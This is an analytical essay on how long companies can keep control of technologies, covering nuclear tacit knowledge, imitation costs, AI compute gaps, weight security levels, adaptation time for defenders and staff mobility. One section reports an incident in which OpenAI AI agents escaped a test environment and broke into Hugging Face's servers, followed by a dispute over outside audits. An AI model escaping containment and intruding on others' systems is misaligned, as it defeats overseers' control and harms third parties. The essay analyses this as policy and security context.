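MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that humanity could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If governments stopped designing and testing them for about two generations, the people with the skills would die without passing them on. The textbooks and diagrams would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to work out much of the rest again. But people would still know that a bomb is possible and that both uranium and plutonium work, so they would not have to try every route at once, and the nuclear power industry would keep many of the relevant skills alive. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among several changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

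The dates in the table are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they seem. Every country on the list had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country devastated by war. Many of the designers were also resisting a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgement, although the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered. The first bomb that each later country tested seems to have worked, which is surprising if success depended on skills that most of them had had no chance to learn. Three of the four countries that followed the United States in moving from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb did so faster than the Americans, so tacit knowledge may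 matter most for a country's first bomb.

Michael Dennis, a historian writing in the CIA's journal, draws a more cautious conclusion that fits these facts better. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he judges that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but is likely to make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

### Complexity and the price of imitation

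*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that latecomers no longer have an advantage in developing them. Scholars of international relations have often assumed that latecomers do have an advantage, because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. The paper agrees that this was once true of weapons, and its example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete when it entered service in 1906. Germany had comparable ships within three years. The paper's modern case is China's attempt to match American stealth fighters, which are hard to detect by radar.

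In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis write that Chinese engineers could draw on a theory of stealth that had been public since 1962, the wreck of an American F-117 and the results of cyber espionage. China still had not matched American stealth aircraft, partly because of its trouble with jet engines. The Gillis explain in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that a very small flaw can make a modern aircraft fail or show up on enemy radar. Such flaws are harder to find in a complex aircraft because its parts affect one another. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred parts in 4,950, and an engineer with a stolen drawing of each part would learn little about most of those pairs.

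The journal printed responses to the article from Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh, along with the Gillis' reply, in *Correspondence* (2019). Later events make China look like weaker evidence for the article's argument. CAPSS (2025), an Indian think tank that studies air power, expects China to be the first country to fly a sixth-generation fighter, one generation beyond the aircraft the Gillis studied, and thinks observers underestimated its ability to produce new designs. This doesn't refute the argument about matching performance, because a new design may still perform worse than an older American one. But it suggests that a country can spend years failing to copy the leader and, in the process, learn to produce its own designs. The American F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, so even a very complex product protected by a good deal of secrecy gave a lead of about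 twelve years.

Stealth fighters are an extreme case. For ordinary products, the classic figures come from *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981), which uses firms' data on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long, but in roughly half the cases the imitator's costs were either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. In about one case in seven, the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator, often because the innovator had know-how, not disclosed in patents, from making related products. Patents also gave little protection, since rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years.

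These averages are consistent with the view that building a capability helps others build it faster. Suppose an innovator spends 40 months on a product, and a rival with no project of its own starts work on the day the product appears. At the average ratio, the rival will need 28 months. The innovator has a lead of more than two years, but if the rival would have needed 40 months without an example to follow, the innovator has also saved the rival a year.

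Competitors could buy the 48 products and take them apart, so a company that keeps its technology on its own premises might do better. The sample is also more than forty years old and contains hardly anything like modern software.

### A tenth of the compute

In AI the main scarce input is compute. Money, export controls and the supply of chips all limit how much of it a company can get. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference by using it more efficiently.

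Companies behind the leaders could try to invent better methods. But this takes compute too, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and researchers can only find out by training larger models, so a company with less compute can test fewer ideas at a realistic size. Some inventions also save a larger share of compute for companies that use more of it. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

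A company that copied a leader's methods would still lag behind. Even if it learned the full recipe for a new model on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader worked on the next one. In practice, companies learn much less than the full recipe. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use far more compute on experiments than on the final training of the models they release. They would be unlikely to do this if they could get the results of those experiments from their American competitors.

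Knowledge also flows back to the leaders. They read academic papers, hire from smaller competitors and can study any open-weight model in detail. If both sides learn equally from each other, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. A company with little compute needs a source of knowledge that helps it more than it helps the leaders. The most likely source is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could shrink the gap several times over without closing it.

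Some leading AI companies will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. The leaders can also run more copies of their best models to help with their own research. Epoch AI expects this to matter much more within a few years, in which case the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Chinese companies may still get more compute by smuggling chips, renting time on computers abroad or, eventually, making better chips at home.

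Data from Epoch AI's index of test results, up to the end of 2025, fit part of this argument. American companies had made every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. For instance, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored about 145, the same as a small OpenAI model from that April. OpenAI's larger GPT-5, released in August, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 7 × 10²⁵, about sixteen times as many.

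Seven months is a short lag for such a large gap in compute. If everyone's compute quadrupled each year and nothing else affected model quality, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about 20 months to reach the leader's present level. If the real lag is seven months, followers must be gaining a lot from better methods, whether copied, invented or learned from the open literature. The compute gap seems to be a better explanation for why followers have not overtaken the leaders than a reason to expect a long lead.

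Know-how and scarce inputs also give a company no protection from rivals that are just as rich. When OpenAI announced o1, the first "reasoning" model, in 2024, Anthropic reportedly had a working version of the method within about two weeks. An Epoch AI writer heard this only by word of mouth but finds it plausible.

### Ways round the barriers

A rival that lacks tacit knowledge can hire someone who has it. In the 1930s, physicists often failed to build a cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, from the many papers that Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley had published. When Merle Tuve decided to build one in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked. Such hiring is consistent with the view that tacit knowledge makes copying hard, but it means that the barrier depends on an employer's ability to keep a fairly small number of people.

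Engineers can also build a skill into a machine. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Today a laboratory can buy a machine and train someone to use it. But buying equipment does not always remove the need for skill. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs for its nuclear weapons project from Western companies. It was still short of skilled people, and by the time of the war it had neither a finished bomb design nor enough enriched uranium. An Israeli air raid in 1981 caused some of the delay by destroying a reactor that might have supplied plutonium.

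AI models may now be able to supply some of the missing expertise. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with photographs, and is meant to include knowledge that is hard to find in print. Expert virologists with internet access answered about 22% correctly within their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44%. A model like that might well notice from a photograph of Collins's laser that the wire was too long. But advice can't give a beginner manual skill, and someone still has to do the work and see whether it succeeds. The barrier will probably fall sooner in software than in metalworking or biology, because a model can write a program, run it and correct its own mistakes in minutes.

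A thief who has the weights of a finished model can run it without any of the skill that went into training it. But to train a better model, the thief would still need all the know-how and scarce inputs that the original engineers had.

A different problem, according to the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), is that export controls won't stop a determined state from building gas centrifuges. These machines enrich uranium by spinning it at great speed, which separates the lighter atoms that a bomb needs from the heavier ones. Governments try to stop centrifuges from spreading by restricting exports of special materials and parts. Kemp argues that a small team with fairly ordinary machine tools could still make a simple type, developed by the Soviet Union in the 1950s, without foreign help. The best modern centrifuges are much harder to build,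 but a state that wants only a few bombs can use thousands of poor ones instead. On this argument, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on persuading states not to want them.

Kemp's argument doesn't contradict the Gillis' because the two concern different aims. An air force whose fighter is slightly worse than its enemy's may lose the war, so it needs to match the best. But a state that wants to threaten a city can do it with a crude bomb made using out-of-date centrifuges. MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar concession in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, written for a newspaper in 1995, where they say that nothing in their research rules out someone putting together a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts.

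### Where the view fits best

Know-how and scarce inputs best protect physical products that have many interacting parts, need years of expensive testing and are useful only if they are about as good as rival products. Stealth fighters fit this description closely. The TEA laser fits it only in part, because it was cheap and a laboratory that failed to build a working one could try again the following week.

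An AI model is slow to copy while its developer is training it, because competitors need scarce chips and a skilled team, and the model they are trying to match keeps improving. Once the model is finished, only security keeps others from copying its weights.

The value of a delay also depends on what the technology is used for. A company that sells AI models loses customers if it falls seven months behind, so its competitors' lack of compute helps the leader a lot. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only a model that can find a flaw the hospital hasn't fixed. If a second model with that ability becomes available seven months after the first, the hospital has had only those seven months to repair its systems, even if the leader has a much better model by then.

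## The view that control buys time, and what that time costs

Someone can think control is worthwhile while accepting that a company's success speeds up its rivals and that a shortage of skill or compute only slows them down. On this view, no company keeps a capability to itself permanently, but a delay is valuable if other people use it to prepare.

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when attackers can do it. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner would accept some of these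 measures to gain a year or two, but thinks that trying to keep control permanently would fail and would require more and more surveillance.

### Why a lead in any one capability runs out

Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. A government that wants to know who could train the world's best model can watch a few companies with enormous data centres. If it wants to keep everyone from having a model that helps a novice attack a power grid, it must watch more people every year, because such a model keeps getting cheaper to train. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

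Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the falling cost of reaching a given AI capability to better chips and better training methods. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by the American research organisation RAND, that the compute needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over two years, better chips halve the cost once and better methods halve it three times, cutting it to a sixteenth. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million in two years and $400,000 in four. One actual case comes fairly close to this rate. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million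 in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues call this the "access effect". The same improvements also have a "performance effect", because a leader who still spends $100 million gets a better model than before. A company can therefore stay ahead for as long as it keeps spending and still lose control of every capability it develops. Its general lead can also disappear if the technology reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending has improved them very little since.

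Secrecy about methods could slow the access effect. If followers benefited only from cheaper chips, the cost would take eight years instead of two to fall to a sixteenth of its original level. That is the most such secrecy could achieve, because followers also invent their own methods and hire people who know the leader's. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that people changing jobs had become the main way such improvements spread, because the leading companies had stopped publishing them.

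### What people can do in the meantime

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing who has it. The paper compares this to preparing for a hotter climate, which a country probably needs to do as well as cutting its emissions.

Its main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up confidential files. The company can make this harder to attempt by keeping its employees' names and contact details off the internet. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff, or by letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. It can also limit the damage if the attack succeeds by planting false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer of the stolen files can't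 tell which are real. None of these steps depends on which AI model the criminal used or on whether its developer tried to restrict it.

Toner outlines a larger programme for whole countries. Governments could help power and water operators improve their security against hacking, and could pay for defensive software that uses the best models before attackers have equivalents. They could prepare for engineered diseases by screening orders for DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and funding drugs that work on many viruses. Some of these measures would take months and others many years. A government can buy masks quickly if it has the money, but a universal flu vaccine may take longer to develop than any lead a company could hope to have.

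The developer can help directly because its model is better than anything the attackers have. Pilz and colleagues suggest using leading models to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models, which is the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They doubt this works equally well in every field. A very good model for predicting the shapes of proteins might still fail to find a cure for a poison designed with a slightly worse one.

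### When the lead is long enough

For defenders to finish in time, the lead has to satisfy a simple condition:

*lead ≥ delay before defenders get a warning + time they need to prepare*

The relevant lead is the company's lead over whoever would misuse the capability or give it to someone who would. That lead may be much shorter or longer than the company's lead over its main competitor.

Suppose a new model finds a serious flaw in a program that 900 hospitals use, and a criminal gang will have an equally good model five months later. The developer warns the program's maker the same day, and the maker issues a fix at once. If the hospitals take three months to install it, they finish two months early. If they take nine months, at a steady 100 hospitals a month, 400 are still vulnerable when the gang gets its model, and the last stays vulnerable for another four months.

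The second case fails the condition, but the delay has still done a lot of good. One way to see this is to count hospital-months of exposure, each being one hospital vulnerable to the gang for one month.

| Time for all hospitals to install the fix | No lead | Five-month lead | Five-month lead, warning two months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1,350 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine months | 4,050 | 800 | 1,800 |

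Even with the slow hospitals, a five-month lead removes about 80% of the exposure. If the developer keeps the discovery quiet for two months while it decides what to do, the lead removes only 56%, because defenders have less time to act.

A partial success like this is useful against ordinary crime, where the damage grows with the number of victims, but much less useful if a single attack would be a catastrophe. For example, if all 900 hospitals share a blood-supply database that the gang can reach from any of them, leaving 400 hospitals vulnerable is nearly as bad as leaving all 900 vulnerable.

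The example understates the risk to defenders in two ways. In the example, the fix reveals nothing about the flaws, but attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, which may let them attack the slower hospitals well before month five. The example also includes only one batch of flaws. If better models find a new batch every four months, the slowest hospital will always be exposed to at least one. It would then need to install fixes faster, because a longer lead over the first batch would not help with later ones.

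### How a company can lengthen the lead

Each measure a company can take blocks only some of the ways a capability can get out. Protecting the weights is the most urgent, because using a stolen model costs so little compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) contrasts the reported $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 with the less than half a cent it costs to have the model process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

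Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. Hardly anyone needs to read the files directly, so a company can route nearly all use through software that never releases a copy. The files for a frontier model also run to terabytes, so the company can slow a theft by capping the speed at which data leaves its servers, as Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to do. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to leave, which would give the security team time to notice. The cap would not protect an idea that fits on a page, because a page of text would leave in a fraction of a second.

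RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later added a matching scale for "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that improve models.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What protecting know-how at this level involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Standard business controls and need-to-know access |
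| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal classification, separated networks, insider-threat programmes and checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stricter forms of level 4, possibly with government help |

A company protects know-how mainly by splitting its research into compartments and telling each person only what their work requires, so that one careless or disloyal employee, or one stolen laptop, gives away only a fragment. Some people still have to see the whole, such as senior managers and whoever puts the parts together. Compartments also can't stop two people who know the same secret from discussing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for an adversary to obtain such know-how. The experts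 they consulted thought that even attackers with few resources could exploit human weaknesses, for example when an employee says too much at a conference or a party.

Delaying publication prevents others from learning about the technology in the easiest way, by reading the paper. Employees can still take what they know to another employer, except where the law lets the company enforce a non-compete agreement. If the company is selling a product that plainly works, others can also still see that the technology is possible.

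Structured access and customer checks let the company withhold the model's weights from customers and refuse or cut off anyone suspicious. But customers can still study the model's answers, and an approved customer may give access to someone who would have failed the check. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, reports that outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

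Suppliers and contractors are hard to police because the company doesn't employ their staff or control their computers. It can make them sign confidentiality terms and, as RAND suggests for the higher security levels, divide the work so that no supplier sees all of it. The terms let the company sue after a leak, but they don't protect it if a supplier has poor security or uses the experience it gained on the job to do better work for other customers.

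Toner adds that giving the warning earlier also gains time, without closing any route. If a company tests a model during training, or can forecast what next year's model will do, defenders can start preparing before the capability exists. The delay before the warning is then negative. Toner thought in early 2025 that this point had already come for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of doing so.

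### What the leading companies have in place

Companies do not publish the RAND level they have reached. In May 2025, the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3 in 2026. If that is right, they can expect to stop a criminal gang but not an intelligence agency with time and money to spend on them.

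Level 5 is still mostly a plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* is working out how to reach it, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and they claim only that such security could "plausibly thwart" the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a possible design for a data center that runs models at this level, with physically one-way data links, software that operators can't readily change, and few connections to the outside world. A company could run a finished model there for a few users, but would have trouble serving millions of customers or changing the model every week.

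### What control costs the company and everyone else

Strict security slows research, because researchers get many of their ideas from each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first two security levels add little burden and a company could reach the third without changing beyond recognition, while the fourth and fifth would probably change how it works. They expect protecting know-how to hurt productivity more than protecting model weights, since a company can lock up a file without restricting what its staff say to each other.

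By slowing research, secrecy can also reduce the lead it is meant to protect. In an earlier example, a developer succeeded in month 12 and a rival followed in month 17, although the rival would have needed until month 24 alone. If strict compartments delay the developer to month 15 but keep the rival from learning anything, the lead grows from five months to nine. But if another rival was due to succeed in month 13 without any help, the developer now comes second. Secrecy therefore helps against rivals that rely on the developer's work, but it may cause a company to fall behind an equally good competitor.

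Lost sales are easier to count. If a model would have earned $200 million a month, a company that withholds it for five months gives up $1 billion, and the benefit goes mostly to hospitals and other people who pay the company nothing. The company also still has to pay for the chips. Companies do sometimes accept such losses. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after the model failed the company's safety tests. But a company will find it hard to do this repeatedly if its competitors are not waiting.

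Control also gives the company power over other people. While only one developer has a model that finds software flaws, that developer decides whose software to repair first. A hospital whose supplier is left out has the same flaws as everyone else and gets no warning. Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to face less competition, or even hold a monopoly, whenever only they have a new capability. They think these developers could make the advantage last by building the model into products that customers find hard to leave. Bernardi and colleagues count spreading decision-making power more widely among the benefits of open-weight release, although they also note that people have used open models to make sexual images of real people without consent.

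### Secrecy and outside evaluation at OpenAI

A company that asks the public to trust its controls has to let somebody check them, and the checkers need to see things the company would prefer to keep secret. This problem was part of the context when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff in autumn 2026.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. The third person, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety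 team. METR published its report in late August. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company might have limited an independent audit of the incident.

The dismissals became public on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they had given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. The company later described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an evaluator, and denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that security staff had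 asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on an app that OpenAI considered unapproved. The company said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The three researchers gave their account in a letter on 8 October and in separate posts. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the company within minutes.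 According to the letter, Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni's view that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Nobody outside the company can settle this, because OpenAI has not said what information it means. Both accounts may be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still do it through a channel the company forbids, and a company protecting its know-how has good reason to object to messages that vanish before it can check them. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says that internal policies "were being developed in real time". If so, the staff may have had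 to guess where the limits were.

Whoever is right, other employees may now say less to evaluators than the rules allow. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their case to justify giving METR less access. In April 2024, OpenAI had also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over alleged leaks. He later attributed his firing to sharing a safety document with outside researchers, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*.

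A company can reduce this conflict by deciding in advance what evaluators may see and by treating them as part of the compartment, with contracts and approved channels. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors within the company. OpenAI agreed and said later in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Each auditor also adds to the risk of a leak.

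### Is the time long enough, and does anyone use it?

The objection that the delay is too short has become stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for hacking at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Hospitals that update every three months could still prepare in that time, but those that take nine could not. Toner also worries that a discovery could suddenly make models already in public hands much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no time to prepare, because nobody can withdraw those models.

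Other critics doubt that defenders will use whatever time they get. The developer pays for the delay, but thousands of organisations must pay for their own preparations, and they have other uses for the money and may not believe the warning. A government could easily take five months to decide who should pay. Pilz and colleagues think that the leading companies may not build defences without government contracts, and that some defences would need legal permission to operate inside sensitive networks or to monitor private messages.

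There is some evidence on the other side, as Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to upgrade their own encryption sooner than they had intended because of the weaknesses their models found. But they learned of the weaknesses before anyone else and had the engineers to respond. A small water company has neither advantage, and Toner's programme would most need to reach organisations of that kind.

People who worry about acceleration object instead that the developer created the danger it is giving others time to prepare for. In the example above, the rival gets the capability in month 17 instead of month 24. If defenders would have started preparing in month 12 on the strength of forecasts alone, the developer has cut their time from 12 months to five. If they would have done nothing until they saw a working model, the developer has given them five months they would not otherwise have had. So the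 case for building something to warn people about it depends heavily on how well they would respond to warnings without a working model. Toner's support for better forecasting makes sense in either case.

Critics also disagree about what to do when the time runs out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and that this effort has been at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Those who want permanent restrictions on AI reply that some capabilities may have no good defence, in which case a delay only postpones the harm. Toner admits that the strategy could fail if progress is very fast, and does not offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control. Pilz and colleagues want governments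 to watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict them early, while few organisations can afford to develop them.

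## How much knowledge leaves with staff

All sides of this dispute accept that departing employees take knowledge with them, but they disagree about how much a new employer can do with it and how soon. A company can keep control only until somebody resigns if one resignation gives a rival the whole technology, but it can lose people every month and stay ahead if the rival still has years of work to do.

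### What a leaver may take

An employer owns its code, designs and documents, but not its engineers' general skill. Courts can punish someone who copies the files to a private account. Remembered facts can also be trade secrets, but the old employer will rarely find out if an engineer uses them. Samuel Slater brought the design of English cotton-spinning machines to America in 1789 largely from memory, while A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s.

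The law is also unclear on knowledge of what failed. A record of failed experiments can be a trade secret, but a court can hardly order an engineer to repeat the experiments. The engineer can also pass the knowledge on without revealing any detail, by telling a new colleague who proposes a method, "I wouldn't spend time on that."

What a researcher knows from past experiments can be worth more than the code. Suppose a laboratory has tested 20 changes to its training method at $5 million each and found three that help. A rival that steals the code gets those three without paying for the search. But its engineers will then look for further improvements, and will probably think of many of the 17 changes that didn't help. Testing all 17 would cost $85 million and take months. A researcher who worked on the original tests can tell them which ones to skip, and can help them judge new ideas that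 neither company has tried.

### How long industrial secrets last

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly information reached their rivals. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and about how the result worked in detail within about a year.

A rival that learns early of a company's decision to develop a product can greatly shorten the company's lead. In an earlier example, a product took 40 months to develop, and a rival that waited for the launch needed another 28 to imitate it. If the rival instead hears of the project in month 15 and immediately starts its own, it will finish in month 55 even if it takes the full 40 months. That cuts the innovator's lead from 28 months to 15, although the rival has to commit to a product that nobody has yet shown to work.

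Mansfield's averages cover every route, including suppliers, customers and patents, so they don't show how much staff contributed. They also describe ordinary commercial secrets. And a rival that knows how something works may still be unable to make it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of how often organisations cite each other's work, puts the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Part of that lag is time spent writing up and publishing results, but much of it is probably the time firms need to use what they have learned.

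Staff can pass on knowledge without resigning, so preventing resignations would not be enough to keep it inside the company. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of the know-how engineers need is too specialised to be published, and that the people most likely to have it often work for competitors. Asking one of them takes less work than developing it independently. Von Hippel found that engineers at competing American steel mills regularly traded know-how in this way.

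In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut tried to isolate the effect of people changing jobs. They studied important semiconductor patents and the patents that cited them. They traced the inventors' careers through patents too, since an engineer who patents for one company and later for another must have moved. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, nearby companies cited a patent more often than they would have if location made no difference. This happened more where engineers often moved between local firms.

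Patents are public, so Almeida and Kogut were measuring who built on ideas that anyone could read. Their result fits the view that people supply knowledge missing from published instructions, but we can learn less from it about secrets.

A later study suggests that much of this knowledge stays with the person who brought it. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) estimated that after a firm hires an inventor, its use of that inventor's earlier patents rises by about 219%. But the recruit's own work accounts for almost half of the increase, and the recruit remains important for years. If the knowledge spread quickly to new colleagues, the recruit's share should have fallen. So a rival that hires one of a company's experts may gain only that person's work for quite a long time before its other staff learn the technique.

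### Whether non-competes help

A company can try to delay staff from taking knowledge to competitors by using non-compete agreements, but California has refused to enforce most of them since 1872. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that this refusal helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston, where courts enforced them.

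Gilson starts from the weakness of trade secret law, which does little to protect knowledge that engineers carry in their heads. A non-compete protects it better, because a court only has to check where the engineer works, and after a year or two much of the knowledge will be out of date. Each company would like to keep its own staff while hiring freely from the others. California law stopped companies from enforcing non-competes, so they all lost secrets to each other and benefited from the ones they gained.

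Later research partly supports this. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Other Californian computer clusters had similar rates, which suggests that state law played some role. But people in other Californian industries changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

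Michigan provides a better test because it changed its law. In 1985 it repealed some old antitrust rules and, apparently by accident, its ban on non-competes. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared inventors there with inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), they estimate that the change reduced moves between employers by about 8%, and by more among people with narrow technical specialities. Marx, Singh and Fleming later found that enforcement also encouraged inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and economists estimated that the ban raised mobility by 11%.

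These effects are modest, but they are averages over many workers, including some who had signed nothing, so a strict agreement probably has a larger effect on the person who signed it. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, held some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year. That is a long time in a field where Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. Google can't do the same in California, where most of its main competitors are based.

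### Job changes among AI researchers

Two large studies have looked specifically at AI workers. *AI Spillover is Different* uses 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track moves between more than 16,000 American companies. It estimates how much a company's output rises when the firms it hires from have invested in AI. The gain is two to three times as large as the gain from hiring ordinary IT staff, after adjusting for the number of people involved.

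Companies gained a lot from hiring people who had worked at firms with few layers of management and constant experiments, but little or nothing from hiring others. According to the study, this is because the first kind of firm trains generalists, who have seen how data, models and customers fit together. If this is right, a company that limits each employee to one part of the work reduces what a leaver can take, because it turns generalists into specialists. But it may also remove some of the conditions that made its staff so good.

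The study measures sales and productivity, and most of the 16,000 companies it covers use AI without building frontier models. A bank that hires a good data scientist from Airbnb may become more productive without learning anything Airbnb wanted to keep secret.

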